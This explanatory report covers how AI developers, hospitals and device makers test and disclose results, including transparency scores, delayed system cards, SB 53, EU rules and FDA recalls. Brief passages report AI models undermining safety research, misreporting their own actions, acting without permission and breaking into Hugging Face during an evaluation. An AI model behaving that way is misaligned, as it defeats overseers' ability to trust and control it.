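Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored model developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their data, models, tests and effects on society. It is the third edition:

| Edition | Developers scored | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 |
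| May 2024 | 14 | Developers submitted reports | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six | 41 |

The average openness score rose and then fell sharply, partly because of how it was measured. In 2024, developers could earn points by disclosing new facts in the reports they submitted. For 2025, the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by 5, but both had submitted reports in 2024 and neither did in 2025.

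Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the three highest scorers. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, and Meta's fell by 29, to half its previous level. Because the questions changed, it is hard to say how much of each fall reflects greater secrecy.

Developers disclosed many evaluations, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Suppose 30 of a test's 100 questions were in the training data. A model that gets all 30 right and 60% of the other 70 scores 72%. A builder whose customers ask new questions should expect 60%, but can't work that out without knowing the overlap.

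IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the project, concludes in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. Developers that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. A high score shows that a company disclosed a lot, not that its models are safe, because a developer can earn the points by publishing its test results in full even if they are terrible.

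### Models released before their safety reports

In 2025, three leading developers released models before, or without, the usual safety document:

| Model | Public release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March, as a preview | Short card on 16 April, longer report in late June |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No safety report |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | Card dated 20 August |

On 2 April, Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested Gemini before the release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that the company publishes one detailed technical report per family of models, after general release. The first card had six pages. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes one governance expert who called it "meager".

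Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking a promise it made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. Google said it was keeping its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. The lawmakers wanted companies to treat a model as released from the day the public can use it. This definition is better for users, because a harmful answer does the same damage whether or not the model is labelled a preview.

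OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because it was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This is a fair argument about dangers that grow with ability, such as help with building weapons, because OpenAI had already assessed more capable models. But it does not cover faults of behaviour, such as the flattery that OpenAI introduced in an update to GPT-4o that same month.

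Grok 4 had no model card the day after its release (Willison, 2025) and still had none a week later, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated six weeks after the release, but that is the date of its latest update, so xAI may have published a first version somewhat earlier.

A published card can still leave out the evidence. Meta's card for Llama 4 mentioned tests of whether the model could help attackers with certain weapons, but Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found no details of the tests' method or scope. A company can also publish a criterion that is too easy to meet. xAI's 2025 framework allowed a release if the model was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on the MASK benchmark. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls such thresholds "near-meaningless".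 It adds that xAI did not disclose whether Grok 4 had met another criterion, which required it to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests.

### Longer cards in 2026

System cards have grown quickly. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 had six pages of assessments, while its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200, according to Workroom Productions (2026), a software-testing business. xAI also publishes more than it did when it released Grok 4. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, and the model's potential to help with weapons, hacking and manipulation. In the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, xAI warns against using that model for high-stakes decisions in fields such as finance and law without human oversight and expert validation.

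The results in a longer system card aren't necessarily easier to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's own testing software, on very large computing budgets, or on configurations that customers can't buy.

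Simula also found unfavorable results under reassuring headlines in the card. The card reported that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. It was also worse at resisting prompt injection. A reader needs the underlying rates to judge the first result, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. Simula found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 reported similar declines. It judged that Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about test questions that had leaked into training data.

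Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these unfavourable results, since a company that wanted only to advertise its model could have left them out. Simula describes a weakness of emphasis, which a careful reader can correct for.

System cards also accompany models that companies release, so they seldom show how often tests stop a release. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was a rare exception. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model had become less honest about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. If developers regularly published such decisions, outsiders could judge how strict the release criteria are in practice.

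### Scoring companies on their promises

Several developers promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models, protect them and report on their limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using only what the companies had published. On average, they earned just over half the available points. Eleven earned none for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

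The low score on weights shows a limit of this method, because a company may have excellent protection but avoid describing it so as not to help thieves. The study acknowledges that companies could keep their promises without publishing evidence, since only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Its scores therefore measure how well the public can confirm that companies kept their promises, rather than how often they did.

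In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five developers answered. For risk assessment, which covers internal and external testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are expert opinion, and the reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so its grades reflect concern about catastrophes more than about everyday product faults.

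The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Because a company can avoid breaking a voluntary promise by changing it first, anyone scoring companies on their promises has to compare old versions with new ones as well as check conduct against the current text.

### What California requires

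California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish some of this information. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that catastrophic risks are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

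Developers must also publish a transparency report before they release a new or substantially modified model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card with this information meets the requirement. A three-week delay like Google's in 2025 would now be hard to defend for a model the law covers.

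Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. JD Supra's *California SB 53* notes that they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years. California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

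The builder of the claims assistant would learn little from the law about ordinary mistakes, since wrong advice about flood cover is not a catastrophic risk. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify what companies publish and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law more favourably, as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but agrees that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

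An early dispute over California's AI safety law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

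OpenAI based its view that the model lacked this independence on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted that it had no definitive test. The watchdog could raise the question because the framework and the system card were public, but it could not answer it from outside. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

SB 53 also has gaps. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

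### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the language model in the claims assistant. They must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give builders the information they need to use the model properly, and publish a summary of their training data. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that includes its evaluations. They publish summaries of these documents only when doing so is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Developers can therefore share most test results with only the regulator, whereas California generally requires a public report.

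The EU could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the research group AIAL, found 39 of the training-data summaries and estimated that about 20 were missing. AIAL gave most of the summaries it found a C for transparency. The summaries cover data rather than tests, but they suggest that a legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee useful detail. For instance, most developers named well-known collections of web pages without stating which version they had used.

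### Does silence mean that nobody tested?

A company's silence about testing is stronger evidence that it did not test when most companies that test publish their results. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies test their agents and 20% of those publish the results. Twelve companies publish and 88 are silent, but 48 of the silent ones did test, so a silent company is more likely than not to have tested. If 90% of the companies that test published their results, only 46 of the 100 would be silent, and six of those would have tested.

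Failure to publish test results is therefore stronger evidence against a leading model developer, which has promised to publish and whose rivals do so, than against a firm that sells workflow software. But even a leading developer may not report every test. The lawmakers complained that Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked substantive detail on external evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google later said that the institute and other outside testers had tested the model. If so, it would have been a mistake to conclude from the card that no outsider had tested the model.

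In other cases, companies publish no test results because they neglected to test. The FTC alleged, after an investigation, that Rite Aid had never tested the accuracy of its facial recognition. A shopper could not have told from the lack of published results whether Rite Aid had tested carefully or not at all.

Researchers can also overlook documents that exist. AIAL found some companies' summaries, including Google's and Anthropic's, by accident on separate pages. It was also unsure whether one OpenAI model lacked a required summary or was covered by the summary for a related model.

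An insurer choosing a product can ask a supplier that hasn't published its test results to share them under a confidentiality agreement. If the supplier refuses, the insurer can't rely on any tests the supplier may have run and needs to do more of its own. It doesn't have to establish whether the supplier was negligent.

### Why developers withhold results

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some results private. A detailed account of how testers got around a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same. Published test questions can end up in training data and spoil later tests. Test methods can reveal trade secrets, such as how a company improves its models. The study of White House commitments adds that a company may not have the authority to disclose information it has shared with governments or other companies.

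These reasons justify withholding particular details, but not a whole report. A developer can publish the model version, the number of cases, the failure rate and the date without printing any dangerous prompts. To prevent leaks, it can show a few sample questions and let an outside body run the rest. It can also disclose how much the training data overlaps with a test without revealing the questions.

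The trade secrets argument is harder to assess. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM may have fewer secrets to protect than the developers of the most capable models. Among those developers, Anthropic disclosed more about leaked test questions than OpenAI or Google did, so competition does not seem to rule out such disclosure.

Some developers and lawmakers favour a compromise in which companies show sensitive results only to governments. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports, for instance, that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners before its public launch in July 2026, at the US government's request, so that officials could have its abilities assessed. Private reporting allows experts to examine evidence that would be dangerous to publish. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that reviewed disclosures by 13 organisations,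 objects that such reporting alone can't create public trust. It also does little for the insurer, which can't see the results and needs to know about mistakes in claims as well as threats to national security.

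## What does the record in medicine show?

Medicine has better public records of AI testing than any other field covered so far. In a national survey, most US hospitals say they have tested at least some of their predictive models on their own patients' data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence for medical devices and a database of recalls. These records show that many AI devices reached the market with little published clinical testing, and that manufacturers have recalled about one in twenty AI devices.

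### One survey, two sets of figures

The American Hospital Association, a trade group, surveys hospitals about their information technology every year. In 2023 it asked those using predictive models, such as software that estimates which patients will deteriorate, what share of the models had been evaluated for accuracy, and what share for bias, on data from the hospital or its health system. For each question, respondents could answer "all", "most", "some", "few", "none" or "don't know".

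A *Health Affairs* study led by Paige Nong reported 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). A later brief from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, gave 80% and 73% for the same year. MedTech Dive reports that the study covered 1,696 hospitals that used models, the same number as in the federal brief.

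Most of the gap comes from what each analysis counted. In the brief, 63% of hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and another 17% had evaluated some or a few, for a total of 80%. For bias, the shares were 44% and 29%. The *Health Affairs* figures are close to the "all or most" shares alone. A hospital that had tested one of its ten models would be included in the brief's 80% but not in the 61% in *Health Affairs*.

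The brief left blank answers out of the total, which could explain the remaining difference between 61% and 63%. Suppose 61 of 100 hospitals had tested all or most of their models, 17 had tested some or a few, and three skipped the question. Leaving out those three raises the first group's share from 61% to 63% (61/97) and the two groups' combined share from 78% to 80% (78/97).

The 2024 survey also asked about evaluation or monitoring after launch, and two analyses of it again give different figures. The second is *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025).

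| Analysis | Survey | Models evaluated | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Health Affairs* | 2023 | Apparently all or most | 61% | 44% | Not reported |
| ONC | 2023 | All or most | 63% | 44% | Not asked |
| ONC | 2023 | At least a few | 80% | 73% | Not asked |
| ONC | 2024 | All or most | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| ONC | 2024 | At least a few | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | All or most | 66% | 53% | 53% |

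Everson and colleagues included 1,752 hospitals, compared with 1,587 in the brief, because they also counted hospitals whose models were not connected to the electronic health record. In both analyses, about 1,130 to 1,150 hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy. The added hospitals seem to have tested very little, which lowered the percentage that did.

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals testing at least a few models for accuracy hardly changed, while the share testing all or most of them rose by 8 percentage points. So hospitals that already did some testing seem to have started testing more of their models.

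### What hospitals' answers can show

In 2024, 15% of respondents answered "don't know" for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring. The brief appears to include these answers in its totals. If so, only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested no models for accuracy. Excluding the "don't know" answers raises the share that tested at least a few models for accuracy from 82% to about 96%. The share stays at 82% if we assume that none of the hospitals that answered "don't know" had tested any.

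The survey goes to each hospital's chief executive, who passes it to whoever knows most about the hospital's IT. That person may not have seen the tests. Two thirds of hospitals said a special committee was accountable for evaluating models, and only 41% named IT staff.

The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The analysts gave more weight to answers from the kinds of hospital that seldom replied, grouped by size, ownership, region and similar features. This corrects for a shortage of replies from small hospitals, for instance, but not for careful hospitals being more willing to answer.

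The survey's wording also let hospitals answer yes after limited testing. A hospital could count a test that its health system had run on data from another hospital in the group, even if its own patients were older or sicker. The survey had no question about how many patients a test covered or when it took place, so a hospital that launched a model in 2021 and first tested it two years later could have answered yes. The American Heart Association (2025) nevertheless said in a press release that 61% of hospitals validated their tools "prior to deployment".

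Testing rates differ widely between hospitals. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in larger systems had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Independent hospitals had not improved since 2023, when their figure was 44%. Local testing was also more common at hospitals that built their own models than at those that bought them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Yet a bought model is more likely to have been developed on different patients.

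The most recent published results cover use but not testing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI. The most common use of all, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Richwine and colleagues say generative AI use more than doubled in a year, but the 2024 figure of about 32% counted only tools built into the health record. The comparable share in 2025 was 61%, so use of these tools roughly doubled.

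In its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), the American Hospital Association asked hospitals what share of their generative tools they had evaluated, including for the usefulness of the generated text, but Richwine and colleagues do not report the answers. The association kept the evaluation questions in its 2026 questionnaire (American Hospital Association, 2026) and added one on AI agents. Until results appear, the survey provides no national figure for how often hospitals test the AI tool they use most.

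### A sepsis model that varied between hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delays in treatment cause deaths. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that uses patients' records to identify those at risk and alert staff. The model's first version used one fixed formula everywhere.

A 2021 evaluation found that this version missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). If 70 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would flag 180 patients, including only 23 of the 70 with sepsis, and miss the other 47. Staff would investigate about eight alerts for every case the model caught.

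Other hospitals got different results with the same version. Researchers usually compare such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital could not have told from another hospital's result, or from a national average, whether the model would be useful on its own wards.

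Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own data and combines many small decision trees, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Its results are better than the first version's. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But performance still varied considerably between institutions, and the model produced many alerts, most of them false. The study advises hospitals to validate the model locally even though it has been trained locally.

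One reason is that the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common sepsis is, which the AUC does not take into account. Suppose the model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients:

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 60 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 48 | 16 |
| False alerts | 94 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 34% | 14% |

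The model is equally good at both hospitals, but nurses at Hospital B would have much more reason to ignore it. Hospital B might choose a higher alarm threshold, which would mean fewer false alerts but more missed cases.

A test that uses each patient's highest score during the whole hospital stay can also credit the model with cases that doctors had already recognised. Hospitals should count only alerts that arrive early enough to change treatment.

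### Testing a model in silence

A hospital can start local validation with old records. UPMC, a large health system based in Pittsburgh, says it tests outside companies' models on past patient data, with names removed, before using them (UPMC Enterprises (2026)). This account comes from UPMC's commercial arm, which has an interest in promoting the platform used for the testing.

Testing a model on old records can make it look better than it will be in use. A blood test taken at 8:00 may not reach the computer until 10:00, but the stored record may show only the earlier time. A test using that record could therefore give the model the result two hours before it was available. Staff may also have corrected mistakes in the record after the patient went home.

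In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on live data from current patients but hides its output from the staff who treat them. The insurer could hide its assistant's decisions from handlers in the same way. The hospital records each score with the time and later compares the scores with what happened to the patients. It can then choose an alarm threshold and work out how many alerts each ward would receive per shift. For sepsis, patients' outcomes are usually known within days or weeks, much sooner than a loan default would be.

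Suppose a hospital admits 1,500 patients a month and 5% develop sepsis. It would see 100 cases in about six weeks. If the model caught 80 of them, its true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. That might be enough to reject a model whose seller promised 95%, but checking the rate for a smaller group, such as pregnant patients, could take years.

A silent trial also gives the hospital a baseline, which is hard to get once staff act on the alerts because early treatment then prevents some of the predicted cases.

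Nobody responds to the alerts during a silent trial, so it can't show whether they help patients. Once the alerts are live, staff may ignore them or may already have noticed the same patients. To find out whether the alerts help, the hospital could introduce them on some wards before others and compare treatment times and deaths. Silent trials also raise an ethical problem, because the model may correctly flag a patient whom staff have overlooked. The hospital should decide beforehand whether anyone will look at the most alarming scores. The American Hospital Association's survey doesn't ask about silent trials, so we can't tell from it how many hospitals run them.

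### How AI devices reach the market

A manufacturer that sells AI as a medical device in the United States normally needs the FDA's permission. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, describe three routes:

- **510(k) clearance** is for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate.
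- **De Novo review** is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.
- **Premarket approval** is the strictest route and is mainly for devices that could cause serious injury or illness.

Of the 691 AI devices that Lin and colleagues studied, 668, or 97%, came through the 510(k) route. For example, a company with software that flags bleeding on brain scans would name an earlier product with the same purpose and provide evidence that its own is as safe and effective. The evidence can include technical tests and stored scans, and the route does not require a new study on patients.

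The route saves manufacturers from proving again what the FDA already accepts about a familiar kind of product. The risk is that the predicate may itself have had little clinical testing. A third device can rely on the second, and small differences can add up over several generations. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to a predicate that did not use AI.

The FDA's public summaries often leave out what a hospital would need to judge the evidence. Lin and colleagues found that 47% of the summaries did not state the study design, 91% reported no assessment of bias, and only 24% gave the sensitivity, the share of true cases that the device detects. Six of the 691 devices (0.9%) had a randomised trial. The paper gives 1.6% because it counts only the 368 devices with a stated design.

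Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. Suppose 30 of 300 patients had the disease and the device found 27 of them. Its sensitivity in the test would be 90%, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 73% to 98%. The FDA may have seen more evidence, since the summaries don't always include everything a manufacturer submitted.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for later evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered clinical trials for 34 devices. For three of these, the trials measured results that matter directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Their title says that three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes", but the true number could be higher, because they identified trials mainly through links in the FDA's summary pages and would have missed trials that those pages did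 not mention.

### Recalls with and without a clinical study

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%). A recall can be a repair or a warning as well as a withdrawal from the market.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share |
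|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled. Because there were so few recalls, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

However, devices with and without a study may differ in other ways, such as whether they include equipment. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment, such as a scanner, and 2.1% of products that were only software. In an invented example, studies make no difference to recalls, and manufacturers recall 10% of products with equipment and 2% of those without. If 60% of the devices without a study include equipment, but only 10% of the devices with a study do, the recall rates for the two groups will be 6.8% and 2.8%. Devices without a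 study would be recalled more than twice as often, even though the studies had no effect.

Ren and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a statistical model that included more than 30 characteristics. For a typical radiology product with equipment and no reported safety problems, the model predicted a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The plausible ranges, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, largely overlap. The model also pulls weak effects towards zero, which is sensible when so many estimates rest on 43 recalls.

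The paper's main conclusion concerns the 180 devices with missing information. After adjustment, their recall rate was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a plausible range from 0.84 (16% lower) to 3.52. Ren and colleagues count this as an increased risk because they require only an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1, a lower standard than most medical studies use. The raw counts show a threefold difference, but it is unclear how much of it, if any, comes from the lack of a study.

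Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a clearer link. In their sample, 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, and the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high (range 1.6 to 4.7) for devices without reported clinical validation. They adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included equipment, which could account for part of the link. The two studies used largely the same devices, so they aren't independent confirmations.

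Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. This figure is exaggerated because many AI devices were new and had had less time to be recalled late. But the risk of recall did fall with age, from about 3.4% of devices in their first year to about 1.6% in each of the next two. Early recalls suggest faults that more testing before release might have found.

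Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Larger companies may also sell more units, giving users more chances to notice a fault.

Some recalls had nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues' list includes a battery that ran down too quickly and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, as well as software that missed too many cases and software that could show the wrong patient's scan. Clinical testing of the algorithm would not have prevented the battery and grease faults, so the overall recall rate is a poor measure of how well companies test their AI.

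### Changes approved in advance

Manufacturers also need to improve their models after release. Normally a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA, which discourages frequent updates. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later.

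The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks the changes could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

For the software that flags bleeding on brain scans, a plan might allow retraining once a year on scans from new hospitals. It might require the new version to catch at least 92% of bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 10% of other scans, on test images the developers have never used for training. If a version caught only 90% of bleeds, the company would have to keep the old one. Extending the software to detect tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

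Such a plan sets the acceptance criterion before anyone sees the results, so the company can't lower it to let a disappointing update pass. But if the company tests many candidate versions on the same images and releases the best, that version may have passed partly by luck. An update that passes the manufacturer's test can do worse at a hospital with older scanners, so hospitals need to know when the version changes.

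### Are low recall rates reassuring?

Manufacturers have recalled about 5% or 6% of AI devices. Lin and colleagues say this is lower than the rate for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which defenders of the current system can cite in its favor. But those other devices include surgical and implanted ones, which can injure patients in ways that image-reading software can't.

Recalls also depend on someone noticing and reporting a fault. Suppose a device misses 15% of brain bleeds instead of the 5% its maker promised. At a hospital with 200 bleeds a year, it would miss 30 instead of 10. Radiologists would find many of these themselves, and might blame the rest on difficult scans. Unless someone counted the misses, nobody would know that the device was missing three times as many bleeds as promised.

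The reporting systems seem to miss many problems. Ren and colleagues searched both the FDA's database of reported problems and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no matching report for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may exist under a different product name, but a hospital could not have relied on these databases for a warning.

The defence is stronger on the kind of testing devices need. For software that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, testing on stored images with known diagnoses is close to the real task, especially if a radiologist reads every image anyway. A randomised trial of every such tool would be slow and expensive, and could keep useful products from patients. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* likewise recommends matching the evaluation to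 the risk.

Lee and colleagues' results give this view some support. Among devices recalled at least once, those validated on stored data averaged 1.9 recalls each, about the same as the 2.0 for those with a prospective study, which follows new patients. Those with no reported validation averaged 3.4. The averages leave out devices that were never recalled, so they don't show that the two kinds of study prevent recalls equally well.

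Stored data are less suitable for testing a tool whose value depends on how staff respond. Old records of patients with sepsis can show whether a model would have flagged them, but not whether a nurse would have acted on the alert after dismissing ten false alarms that night.

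## Why does practice fall short of the guidance?

Hospitals, banks, start-ups and leading AI developers all skip some of the testing, monitoring or record-keeping that guidelines recommend. Researchers and practitioners mainly blame pressure to release products quickly, a lack of skills and test data, guidelines that are too general, responsibility split between companies, and rewards for documents that look good. Each explanation has some support, but it is hard to say how much of the gap each one explains because most of the evidence is practitioners' own accounts. Some of the skipped work may not be worth doing.

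### What 161 studies of practitioners found

The broadest evidence comes from the review by Deng and colleagues, who read 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies cover "responsible AI" work in industry, which includes fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. The older and newer studies differ considerably:

| | Studies up to 2022 | Studies since 2023 | What is still missing |
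|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers saw no link between fairness and their own work | Most can explain why it matters | Training in how to do the work |
| Fairness testing | Rare, often a reaction to a public incident | Some companies have specialist staff and set procedures | Time, money and enough staff |
| Documentation | Often absent | Often a standard task, and for some staff a performance target | Common standards and clear ownership |
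| Tools | Few practitioners had used them | Many use and adapt them | Tools that fit the particular product |

There is fairly good evidence that practitioners have become more aware of AI ethics. Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Other comparisons are weaker because they involve different people. For example, a 2024 survey found more concern about fairness than *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), which surveyed 267 practitioners and interviewed 35.

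More than 120 of the 161 papers reported a lack of knowledge or training, and more than 120 reported that companies gave this work low priority. More than 100 reported that guidelines and tools were too abstract for daily use. These counts show how often researchers heard each complaint, not how many companies have the problem or which problem does the most damage.

The sample is also narrow. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the papers, with an average of 27 participants. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. The review's figures for papers with American participants conflict (about 80% in one passage and 38% in another), but Western countries clearly dominate. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as models that score loan applicants, so the findings may not all apply to products built on language models.

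### Pressure to ship

If deadlines cause the gap, teams should know which tests they are skipping and say they would run them if they had more time, and many do. In studies from 2024 and 2025 that Deng and colleagues describe, practitioners said that unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews, found that teams often gave fairness lower priority than delivery dates, missing features and model performance. Executives have also admitted that their companies bypassed governance to meet deadlines.

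As expected, companies with less money also appear to test less. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups struggled more than large technology companies to find resources for responsible AI. Only five of the 27 AI companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed had dedicated testers.

However, an engineer who did not know how to run a test could also blame the deadline. To distinguish lack of time from lack of knowledge, researchers could give similar teams different amounts of time and compare their tests, but only two of the 161 papers reported a controlled experiment of any kind. More time is of little use to a team that does not know what to test.

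### Lack of expertise and test data

Two studies support the view that a lack of skill is to blame, because people made mistakes even when they had suitable tools. In a 2022 study, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. That often fails because other information can reveal a person's sex, so a hiring model could still penalise women by marking down applicants with career breaks. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. These mistakes are stronger evidence than complaints about poor training, because they don't depend on people's opinions of their own skills.

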